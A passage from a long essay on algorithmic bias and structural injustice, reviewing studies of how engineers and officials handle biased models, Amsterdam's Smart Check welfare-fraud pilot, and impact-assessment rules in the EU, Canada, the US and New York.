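The third step is too weak to support the conclusion. What earns money depends on laws, lawsuits and press coverage, so a company can have a strong financial reason to fix a biased product without any change in who owns it. Profit also can't explain why public bodies have similar problems. Allegheny County wasn't selling anything, yet its documents left out the families who objected to its scoring tool. Balch counts reform among the ways to shift power, often with the state's help.

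The hospital software is harder to classify because it fits both diagnoses. Its manufacturer owned the product and could have changed the target variable at any time. It began work on a better model after outside researchers showed it the problem, which suggests that it had lacked only the knowledge. But those researchers also published their findings, and the prospect of bad publicity may have given the manufacturer a new reason to cooperate.

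Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objects that McKeown doesn't properly analyse intention, on which her category of deliberate structural injustice depends. Suppose a vendor suspects that its score treats some group badly and decides not to check. It doesn't intend the harm or know about it, but it has used its power to stay ignorant. Ignorance can also affect incentives, since on Scheall's account policymakers tend to pursue the goals they know how to reach. Bufacchi also objects that McKeown treats power and domination as much the same thing. The distinction between them is useful here because an engineer may need more power, such as the authority to change a target variable, to protect people.

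If knowledge and power are this closely connected, we can learn more about which one engineers lack from how they acted when researchers gave them more of either than from sorting injustices into types.

### What 400 engineers did with skewed data

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 engineers to write programs that predict people's maths test scores from the kind of facts that appear on a job application. The scores came from an OECD survey of adult skills. Each program then predicted the scores of 20,000 people who weren't in its training data, for 8.2 million predictions in all.

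Most of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was a graded assignment. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, though 31 per cent had worked as software engineers at a household-name company. Another 60 were freelancers who averaged almost four years' experience.

The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups.

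| Group | Training data | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Skewed sample | None |
| Better data | Representative sample | None |
| Reminder | Skewed sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Guidance | Skewed sample | The reminder, plus a jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample |

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the registered plan for the experiment, calls the skewed sample a "dataset of convenience". The sample was selected in a way that was biased against women, and it contained people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. If a sample leaves out most of the women who are good at maths, for instance, a program trained on it will underrate women in general.

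The researchers also varied the rewards. They randomly set the accuracy students needed to pass at one of two levels, and the extra credit for a given improvement in accuracy at one of two amounts. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. Nobody was rewarded directly for fairness, but the 20,000 people were a representative sample, so an engineer who corrected the skew could expect a better result.

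To measure bias, the researchers compared the predictions with people's real scores. They also ran the programs on pairs of candidates who differed only in gender. This worked like the audit study with Emily and Lakisha, except that the programs received each candidate's gender directly rather than through a name.

Most of the bias came from the skewed data. Engineers with representative data produced less bias, and about a third of that reduction came from their own behaviour, as they spent more hours on the task and responded more to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good.

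The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic, not less biased. Leaving aside random noise in the test scores, a program's error has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a program's estimates for women are 10 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Its mean squared error is 100 + 400 = 500. If a reminder makes the engineer more careful and the standard deviation falls to 15, the error drops to 100 + 225 = 325, but the program still underrates women by 10 points on average. A manager who looked only at the error figure would think the reminder had removed the bias.

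Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias. But most of the engineers who received it didn't follow the advice, and the group's programs turned out worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The researchers could randomize who received the guidance but not who understood it, so those who understood it may simply have been better engineers.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote less biased code. Only about 5 per cent of the engineers were Black or Latino, and these roughly twenty people were spread over four groups, so the study can't show much about Black or Latino engineers specifically.

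Engineers from the same demographic group did tend to make similar mistakes, and this was especially true of gender. Similar mistakes make a second opinion less useful. If two programs have the same error variance v, and their errors have a correlation of r, the average of their predictions has an error variance of:

v(1 + r) / 2

Averaging two predictions reduces variance less when they are more strongly correlated. To use invented figures, it removes a tenth of the variance if the correlation is 0.8 and four tenths if it is 0.2. This is why averaging the predictions of two men helped less than averaging those of a man and a woman. So there is a case for mixed teams even if no member's own code is less biased than anyone else's.

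Most of the engineers who received guidance didn't use it, though it was correct and in plain language, which suggests that telling engineers what to do isn't enough. They may have found it too difficult, which is a lack of know-how, or not worth the time, which is a lack of incentive. The rewards had more effect on engineers with good data, so a stronger incentive was of limited use to those without the means to act on it. In a company, engineers often depend on someone else's budget for those means.

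The experiment was about sampling bias and didn't test whether engineers understand structural injustice. The researchers had already decided what the programs should predict, so the engineers didn't have to ask whether a maths test was a good measure of a worker, or why some groups scored lower. In the hospital case, even a perfectly representative sample of patients would have recorded lower spending on equally sick Black patients. An engineer with excellent data and a large bonus for accuracy would only have predicted that lower spending more accurately. The argument from power is about workplaces like this, where engineers are rewarded for the biased product, and the experiment had no such condition. Cowgill and colleagues also caution that many of their results may be specific to their setting.

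Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) ran another experiment with business decision-makers, who have the authority that engineers often lack. They randomly varied which of campaigners' arguments about AI fairness each person saw. Arguments that algorithmic bias is inescapable led managers to abandon AI for manual review and to expect more lawsuits and bad publicity, even when the AI reduced racial and gender disparities and even when engineers could feasibly have made it fairer. Arguments that compared AI with existing practice had the opposite effect.

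Information changes what powerful people do, which supports the view that the problem is a lack of knowledge. But the information may have worked partly through fear of lawsuits, and it led some managers to reject software that would have treated people more equally.

### What people in anti-trafficking work noticed

For *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. Most research on AI ethics at work concerns commercial technology companies, where the profit motive can plausibly explain why principles aren't followed. Do-Ngoc and Carmel wanted to study people who are strongly committed to a moral cause.

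Bad proxies are a serious danger in this field. Some features of escort advertisements that analysts treat as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, and supposed signs of forced labour also appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. Official records have a problem similar to that of the New York police files. A researcher the study calls G pointed out that a change in recorded cases reflects a change in how many people received assistance, not in how many were exploited.

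Some participants didn't seem to notice a possible harm. A works on investigations that look for patterns in visa categories, travel histories, addresses and financial records. When the interviewers asked whether such indicators could lead to profiling by race or nationality, A had almost nothing to say. K, who builds tools for police and border agencies but also has an academic background, did question the categories. K said that if software gives priority only to women and children, it can never rate a man as highly vulnerable.

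Others noticed a problem and decided that something else mattered more. E, who gathers intelligence from the dark web, thought that people who exploit others lose their right to privacy, and that strict data protection hinders the cause. H works on software that rates risk in companies' supply chains. H said that most companies don't care about exploitation until investors press them, and that "we still need to drive revenue first".

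A third group wanted to act but couldn't. D was developing a prototype to assess the risk of forced labour at sea and wanted to spend time with the people who would use it or be affected by it. D's fellowship provided no money, contacts or mandate for this, and D lost motivation. Few people used K's model of vulnerability. F described tools that were discontinued when staff left.

Some concerns did shape the finished product. N's organisation runs a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation, and N assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses, resets after two hours without activity and has a button for leaving quickly. Frontline practitioners wanted photographs of workers so that they could tell apart people with similar names, but B's team decided not to collect them. B said the team could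 do its fieldwork because a research institute has the "luxury of time". G could refuse to share victims' data with the police because G's unit exists to protect victims.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that people needed three things to act on a concern: time and resources, experience of more than one professional world, and a mandate that outlasts the project. Experience of another profession is a source of knowledge, and the other two are forms of power. B and N knew what could endanger the people they served and were in a position to design around it. D had worked out what to do but had no means of doing it. It is less clear what A lacked, because A may never have thought about profiling or may have preferred not to discuss it with a stranger.

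### Farming, toolkits and unpaid work

In *AI through the looking glass*, Ryan, de Roo and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professionals who work on AI for farming and food about structural injustices and inequalities. They found that many of these problems are outside designers' control. For example, a programmer can make a crop-monitoring tool easier to use but has no say in who owns the land or who can afford the equipment. Ryan and colleagues warn that ethics guidelines tend to focus on designers' skills and duties, and so may overlook such problems. They want companies, governments, researchers and the public to discuss these problems together.

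This testimony strongly supports the view that engineers lack the power to act on what they know, though professionals may find it comfortable to believe that they can't fix a problem. The interviews are also some evidence that technical work doesn't prevent people from seeing structural problems, since people inside the industry could discuss them.

In *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 30 machine-learning practitioners a dataset and a brief from an imaginary hospital that wanted to predict which patients would soon be readmitted. The practitioners talked through how they would build the model. The ten who had never worked with fairness metrics then learned to use a fairness toolkit, free software that calculates such metrics and adjusts models to improve them, and did a second task for an imaginary insurer.

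Before the lesson, the ten beginners didn't think about fairness on their own. Afterwards they discussed whether their model's outputs might be unfair and how to weigh one metric against another. But Balayn and colleagues saw no sign that the toolkits made anyone more or less likely to consider wider harms, such as whether the hospital should build the model at all. Some of the improvement may also have come from the interviewer's questions, which one participant credited more than the toolkits.

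Many practitioners used the toolkit uncritically, applying every metric it offered or declaring a model fair once an arbitrary figure looked good. Six of the ten beginners did this, as did four of the nine with moderate experience and two of the eleven with extensive experience. The insurer's task was to predict how heavily patients would use medical services, which has the same weakness as predicting their spending. A toolkit that checks predictions against recorded use would not reveal this weakness.

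How participants had learned about fairness seemed to matter more than the tools. Ten had discussed it with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines, and all ten chose metrics to suit the case. Four others had taken machine-learning ethics courses that introduced toolkits, and they reflected on no harms during the interview. Participants with training in ethics, industrial design or sociology identified more of the relevant harms. With so few people and no random assignment, this evidence is only suggestive, but it favours the view that engineers lack knowledge and gives some support to bringing in social scientists.

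The same interviews also contain much evidence about power. Participants said they could point out harms, but the people who had requested the model made the final decision on whether to use it. One recalled telling a manager in a job interview that a music service should recommend songs worth hearing. The manager replied that these were idealistic thoughts and that the company was all about revenue.

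Some participants said they made no effort to deal with a harm because they didn't know how. Others in the same position searched the research literature for a method. Lack of knowledge can evidently weaken the motive to act, but it doesn't do so in everyone.

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). All worked on responsible AI in some form and already had both concern and relevant training. Ten had studied social science, more than had studied computer science. If lack of knowledge were the main obstacle, these people should have done well.

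They mostly described frustration. Eleven of the 26 did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and some volunteers struggled to fit it into their performance reviews. More than half worked alone. Their organisations usually acted only when the press or regulators forced them to, so some practitioners asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out about a product. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Most practitioners also had no measure of their work's effects, which made it hard to show managers that it was worth paying for.

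Rakova and colleagues then discussed the early findings in a workshop at a machine-learning conference. One recommendation from the workshop was to let employees at every level veto a product. A veto would give engineers power but no new knowledge, so its value depends on whether they can recognise a harmful product.

### What interviews can't show

Interviews are likely to make power look more important than it is, because an engineer can describe a manager who overruled her but not a harm she never thought of. Researchers can partly correct for this by bringing their own list of harms, as Balayn and colleagues did with their set tasks, but they will find only the gaps in engineers' knowledge that they already know to look for.

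People also have reasons to slant their accounts. "They wouldn't let me" is more flattering than "I didn't think of it", and "nobody could have known" may be safer than admitting to a trade-off. Do-Ngoc and Carmel say they studied how people interpret and justify their work, and did not observe any system in development or use. They interviewed no trafficking survivors. Neither their study nor those of Balayn and Rakova can show whether an engineer with more knowledge or power would have made anyone's life better.

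The volunteers are also unusual. Balayn and colleagues did not pay participants, who typically came to learn more about algorithmic harms. Rakova and colleagues recruited only people who were already trying to change their organisations, and 21 of the 26 worked in the United States. Some participants had the knowledge and still made no progress, which shows that knowledge isn't enough. But these samples can't be used to estimate how common such people are, because engineers who have never thought about structural injustice are unlikely to answer an invitation to discuss it.

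### Which diagnosis the evidence favours

The claim that engineers lack knowledge is most convincing at the start of a project, when somebody has to notice that a target or a category is wrong. The beginners in Balayn's study ignored fairness until someone raised it, A had little to say about profiling, and most engineers with skewed data failed to apply a written correction. No one reported that a manager had told any of them to leave the problem alone.

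The view that engineers lack the reason or power to use their knowledge fits best where somebody has already noticed a problem. Rakova's practitioners knew a good deal but mostly waited for a scandal before acting. D knew whom to consult but had no budget. According to Davies and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram never adopted at scale the changes that their own researchers had tested. There is much less evidence for Balch's stronger claim that ownership is the root of the problem, because none of these studies compares similar products under different kinds of ownership.

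If this is right, more knowledge would help most in organisations where engineers can already act on it, and more authority would help most where they already know what is wrong. Existing studies can't confirm this because none has varied knowledge and power separately in a task that involves a structural problem.

### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could ask engineers to build software that ranks patients for extra care, using data from an invented country. A real case would be too easy, since the engineers, or the AI models helping them, might recognise the hospital study. In one region of the country, buses are rare and people seldom see a doctor, so medical spending understates how ill they are. The researchers would suggest predicting spending in their brief, but engineers who suspect a problem could do some extra work and predict illness from laboratory tests instead.

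Researchers would randomly give half the engineers two pages on how transport affects medical care in this country, and the other half two pages on something irrelevant. In a separate random split, half the engineers would earn a bonus for finding the sickest patients and could change the target themselves. The other half would earn a bonus for predicting spending accurately and would need a manager's permission to change the target. The researchers would have told the manager to refuse unless the engineer made a strong case.

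The researchers would then count how many engineers in each condition replaced the target. The percentages below are invented to show the results we would expect if each diagnosis were correct.

| Condition | If engineers lack only knowledge | If they lack only reason and power | If they lack both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither briefing nor power | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Briefing only | 60% | 10% | 10% |
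| Bonus and authority only | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Briefing, bonus and authority | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Offering engineers a bonus for finding the sickest patients also gives them a hint that spending may be the wrong target, so every engineer should read the same statement that the programme exists to help the sickest. After the engineers handed in their work, the researchers would ask them what was wrong with it. An engineer who mentioned the buses but had left the target alone probably lacked a reason or the authority to change it, while one who never thought of the buses probably lacked knowledge.

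About 400 engineers, with 100 in each condition, would be enough for a first attempt. By the usual statistical standards, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting the briefing's effect if it averaged about 14 percentage points. It would have the same chance of showing that the briefing works better for engineers with power than for those without it if the two effects differed by about 28 points. The last column of the table implies a difference of 50 points. Testing the bonus and the authority separately would double the number of conditions and require a larger sample.

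An experiment that offers participants a bonus for a few days' work can't reproduce the fear of losing a job, and it wouldn't test the effects of ownership. A company could get closer to real conditions by running the same comparison on its own teams and products, but the companies whose incentives are most in doubt have the least reason to agree to this.

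## What public bodies learn from audits, consultation and required assessments

Public bodies don't seek profit, yet they find it no easier than companies to notice and correct a system that harms people, which suggests that profit isn't the main obstacle. Officials know most people only through files, often buy software they can't inspect, and have to justify their decisions by rules. Governments have turned to audits, consultation and compulsory assessments to make up for what officials don't know. Amsterdam tested, consulted on and assessed a single algorithm, and gave journalists an unusually full view of what happened.

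### What a case file leaves out

The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments make societies "legible", meaning simple enough for officials to count, tax and administer from a distance. Permanent surnames, standard measures and maps of land ownership all did this. Nobody could run a pension scheme for millions of people without such simplifications, but they leave out whatever doesn't fit the categories, including much of the practical knowledge that people use to get by. Scott blamed several of the twentieth century's planning disasters partly on officials who forgot this.

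Sandy's file at a housing office might show her income, her two children, a change of address and savings that fell to almost nothing in one month. It probably wouldn't show that a developer had bought her building, or that she spent the money on a car because the flat she found was a forty-five-minute drive from work. Software trained on such files could learn that people who move often are more likely to fall behind with the rent. The software would then count an eviction against the tenant, much as the hospital software counted low medical bills against patients who struggled to reach a doctor.

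An official may hear Sandy's story, believe it, and still be unable to act on it. Public bodies have to treat people alike when their recorded facts are the same, and they may have to prove in court that they did. This protects applicants from officials who would help only the people they like. It also means an official can't easily use what she knows about evictions until a rule mentions them.

Officials sometimes hear things that case files leave out. In December 2021, a municipal committee in Rotterdam discussed a "Black Book of Welfare Abuses", a collection of benefit recipients' bad experiences, and invited five of them to speak. Kersing (2026), a doctoral thesis that opens with this meeting, quotes a Mrs Ceylan, who compared benefits to a trap and said, "You come out more damaged than how you entered." A welfare department would need to do much more work to turn that comment into a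 change it could make, such as rewriting a letter or dropping a requirement.

For *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed 16 people who make decisions about AI in public agencies. Legal, technical and social obstacles discouraged these officials from involving frontline staff and the people affected by AI. The officials wanted practical help with involving both groups, because they saw large gaps in knowledge and power between themselves and those groups.

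### Software that belongs to a vendor

Public bodies buy much of their software, but not always through the department that is supposed to check it. Nari Johnson and colleagues (2025) interviewed employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that cities often acquire AI outside the conventional purchasing process. A rule that requires every bidder to report fairness tests doesn't cover tools acquired without bidding.

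Even a careful buyer depends on what the vendor will reveal. To find the bias, a hospital considering the care-management software would need to know that the score predicts spending and have permission to compare scores with its own patients' health records. It could ask for this information and permission in the contract without knowing anything about racial inequality. But it has to ask before it signs, because afterwards staff will have built their routines around the score, and the vendor can refuse to explain a model it regards as a trade secret.

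The people who negotiate the contract may not know what to ask. A procurement officer knows about prices, bids and delivery dates. A nurse might notice that some very sick patients never appear on the list, but she probably has no part in the purchase, and she would notice only after the hospital had paid.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam avoided these problems by building its own model. It also had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and, over six years, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which covers the Netherlands and eight other countries, argues that such risk profiling is a kind of scientific inference, and that states cause harm when they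 assume it is objective and don't use the methods of social science.

Amsterdam began designing its welfare algorithm, Smart Check, in 2019. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, gives the fullest account of what followed. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. An investigation can delay her payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

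Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias than its staff showed. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because recipients have to repay any money they weren't entitled to. In one document, the city predicted that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

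The team chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic contributes to a score. The model used 15 characteristics, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. A score above 0.56 marked an application for investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

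Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in these data. Investigators had labelled more than half of the cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in ordinary practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. The label the model was trained to predict therefore partly recorded what earlier officials had found suspicious.

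### Testing and correcting the model

In May 2022, the city ran the model on about eleven months of recent applications. Staff investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong. The results for the first version depend heavily on how one counts the errors.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
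| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that needless investigations do real harm and that each group should therefore bear an equal share of them. By that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women.

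Dividing the second row by the third gives the share of applications in these data that officials considered not worth investigating, about 53 per cent for Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for non-Dutch ones. The difference may arise because people who struggle with Dutch make more mistakes on the form, because their finances are harder to document, or because officials judged them more strictly. A clearer form would help in the first case and new instructions for staff in the last, but none of the four measures can distinguish between these explanations.

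The city also tested its caseworkers, which public bodies rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias from the algorithm and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened any association the model had learned between suspicion and characteristics common among non-Western applicants. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

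As a side effect, the correction widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the last row of the table, the kind of trade-off that the dispute over COMPAS made famous. Full-time parents, whom the city hadn't looked at, had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that difference also grew.

Obermeyer and colleagues had repaired the hospital software by replacing a target that measured the wrong thing. Amsterdam instead kept its doubtful target and adjusted the weights until the groups' results were equal. This did not require learning why the results had differed, so the city had little reason to expect them to stay equal when new people applied.

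### The council that said no

Before any of these tests, the city had consulted the people it planned to score. The Participation Council was a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups who advised the city on welfare. Officials presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021 and held two more meetings with it. In March 2022, the Participation Council advised the city to stop the project.

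The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, lists the council's reasons. The council thought it discriminatory to treat variables such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It objected to the city's use of personal data and to the lack of democratic control over its algorithms. It also argued that the whole approach was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent.

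Rough arithmetic supports the point about proportion. Of 1,000 applications, about 30 are fraudulent, and caseworkers who flag 7 per cent will flag 70. Even if those 70 include every fraudulent application, about 40 people who committed no fraud will come under suspicion. A better model could reduce that number. Investigations can also help applicants by catching honest mistakes before they grow into debts. People who agree on all these figures could still disagree about whether the investigations were worthwhile, and a bias test couldn't settle that.

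The team removed age and some other variables in response but continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the council would probably never have supported the project because there was "too much emotion in that group". Fear of another scandal was reasonable so soon after the last one. The data protection officer, a city commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. The elected city council learned of it only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

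### The pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The reporters also found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often. It sent more people for investigation than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging was too low because more than half of the cases the model learned from deserved investigation. Raising the threshold would have solved the problem of too many investigations, but not the shift in which groups were wrongly flagged more often.

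The city gives a different account of the model's performance. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer wrong flags, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts may use different comparisons. During the pilot the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so nobody could compare the model with the caseworkers on the same applications.

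The word "inconclusive" is easier to defend. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would be 18.3 per cent. The standard error of that 3.3-point difference is about 1.9 points, so chance alone could plausibly produce it. A larger pilot would have given a clearer answer but exposed more people to needless investigations.

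De Koning and others wanted about one more year to test and improve the model. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot instead, because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. The council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What testing found and what the council knew

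Testing revealed patterns that no benefit recipient could have seen. The council was right to suspect discrimination, but the published accounts give no sign that anyone expected the corrected model to be harder on women and Dutch nationals. The city might also never have measured its caseworkers' bias without the project.

The council asked whether the city should be doing this at all. Its member Anke van der Vliet and other advocates said that recipients had bigger problems, such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, having to document every change in their lives, and the city's distrust of them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed the project, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. He was proposing a different target variable, which a team would not find by testing a fraud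 model, however good its tests were.

*openresearch.amsterdam* says that citizen participation was crucial to the project's development and that the politicians' concerns reflected the council's. The sequence of events suggests that participation played a smaller role. The council's advice changed some variables in 2022, but the project continued for another twenty months and ended only when the pilot produced results that an elected official couldn't defend in public. Still, the council had warned early about the risk of discrimination, which may have made those results harder to ignore.

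The city made little use of what it had learned about its caseworkers. It went back to the old screening, which its own analysis had found to be biased, and by June 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. The city had the knowledge and authority to act, but it may have lacked a reason to hurry, since nobody had to launch or defend a process that had been running for years.

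Amsterdam's city government abolished the Participation Council by decree in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decree doesn't mention Smart Check. The *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) created a successor with six to twelve members, appointed by the city's executive. Members of the old council can't join, so the new one started without anyone who had questioned the Smart Check team. The executive must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time, but the ordinance doesn't require it to publish its reasons for rejecting that advice.

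### Europe's postponed assessment

Smart Check went through several assessments, including one for data protection and one for human rights. The city did the human rights assessment before any European law required it. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require a similar assessment, called a fundamental rights impact assessment, from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they will have to describe how they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm those groups might suffer, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a regulator of the results. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so a successor to Smart Check would probably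 need an assessment.

As of December 2026, nobody is required to carry out the assessment. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, were in force by late July and moved the start to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that the delay rewards companies for releasing systems before the deadline, because those systems may escape most of the high-risk rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

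Article 27 survived industry pressure to remove it, but organisations may now refer to their data protection assessments instead of answering the same questions again. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, counts this among the amendments' "greater allowances". It is sensible where the two assessments overlap. EDRi fears that organisations will use it to skip the remaining questions, since most treat data protection assessments mainly as a matter of security. Keeping records secure would not have stopped the hospital software from ranking sick patients too low.

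The amendments also make it easier for organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. EDRi objects that this will normalise the processing of such data. The concern is serious, given what Dutch authorities have done with data about migrants. But Amsterdam could not have discovered its model's bias without knowing applicants' nationality, so a public body that collects less data to protect privacy will also find it harder to learn whom it harms.

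Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires organisations to identify who might be harmed, but not to explain why those people are in a weak position or how a decision might combine with those of other institutions. Organisations must also take account of information from the system's provider, and an official who knows little about the system may simply copy it.

### What fifteen Dutch pilots found

The best available evidence of how such assessments work comes from fifteen Dutch pilots of the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), the tool that Amsterdam had used. Fourteen organisations, most of them public bodies, began the pilots in 2023, and *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened. FRAIA is a set of questions for discussion among the people responsible for an algorithm, ideally with varied backgrounds. It helps them weigh the algorithm's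 benefits against its effects on people's rights.

Participants generally liked the discussions. Sceptics said afterwards that the discussions had given them new insights, and people were interested to hear how colleagues in other roles had made decisions. This is useful because a lawyer who has never heard how a data scientist chose a target variable can't question the choice.

But some organisations struggled before they reached the first question, because they couldn't tell whether they were using an algorithm or whether it affected anyone's rights. Others couldn't bring all the necessary staff together, or didn't know when an answer was good enough. Straatman and colleagues also report a worry that people would treat the assessment as a formality.

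The organisations had volunteered, and a moderator guided each of them. Even so, the organisers had trouble finding enough participants. Utrecht University, which ran about half of the pilots, had also designed the tool. An office that fills in the form because the law requires it, with a deadline and no moderator, will probably benefit less from it. Since the report is based on participants' impressions, it can't show whether any algorithm treated people better afterwards.

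### Canada's questionnaire and America's change of course

Since 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or support decisions about people, and to publish the result. The department's own staff answer a long online questionnaire, and the resulting score places the system in one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

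One question is whether the people the programme serves are particularly vulnerable. For the hospital software, the correct answer would have been yes, but the hospital would have learned nothing from it about spending as a proxy. Other questions cover precautions, such as whether the department has a documented process for testing its data for bias. If the answers earn at least 80 per cent of the points available for precautions, the risk score falls by 15 per cent. A system at 55 per cent of the maximum would then drop from the third level to the second, where it may make decisions without human involvement. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so its own answers determine how closely it has to supervise the system.

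Compliance seems to have been patchy. In 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues published a register of about 300 automated tools that Canadian public bodies had used or tested. At the time, the federal government had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of the tools were outside the directive's scope, so the gap doesn't show how many departments broke the rule, and outsiders could not easily find out.

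In 2024, the Biden administration told American federal agencies to check whether AI that affected people's rights produced unfair disparities, and to consult the communities affected. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced these instructions with a memorandum on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It gave agencies until April 2026 to start testing such systems before use, monitoring them, offering people a way to appeal, and writing assessments that cover possible effects on privacy and civil rights. The memorandum dropped the specific duty to look for unfair disparities, and it allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive any of the requirements in writing.

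An executive order that same month may matter more. It told federal agencies to stop prioritising enforcement of "disparate impact", a long-recognised doctrine in American law. Under this doctrine, a rule can be unlawful if it hits a protected group harder without good enough justification, even if nobody meant it to. According to the order, the doctrine pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. In December 2025, the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its rules against discrimination in federally funded programmes.

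Structural injustice can arise without anyone intending it, so a law that forbids only intentional discrimination won't reach most of it. Disparate-impact law also gave organisations a practical reason to compare results by race and sex, because a regulator might do so if they didn't. Some of that reason remains, since Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law and workers can still sue. Some states, including Illinois, have gone further. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) explains that Illinois amendments that took effect in January 2026 prohibit discriminatory uses of AI at work and require employers to notify people about its use.

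### New York's hiring audits

New York City chose to rely on outside auditors. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = (group's selection rate) / (highest selection rate of any group)

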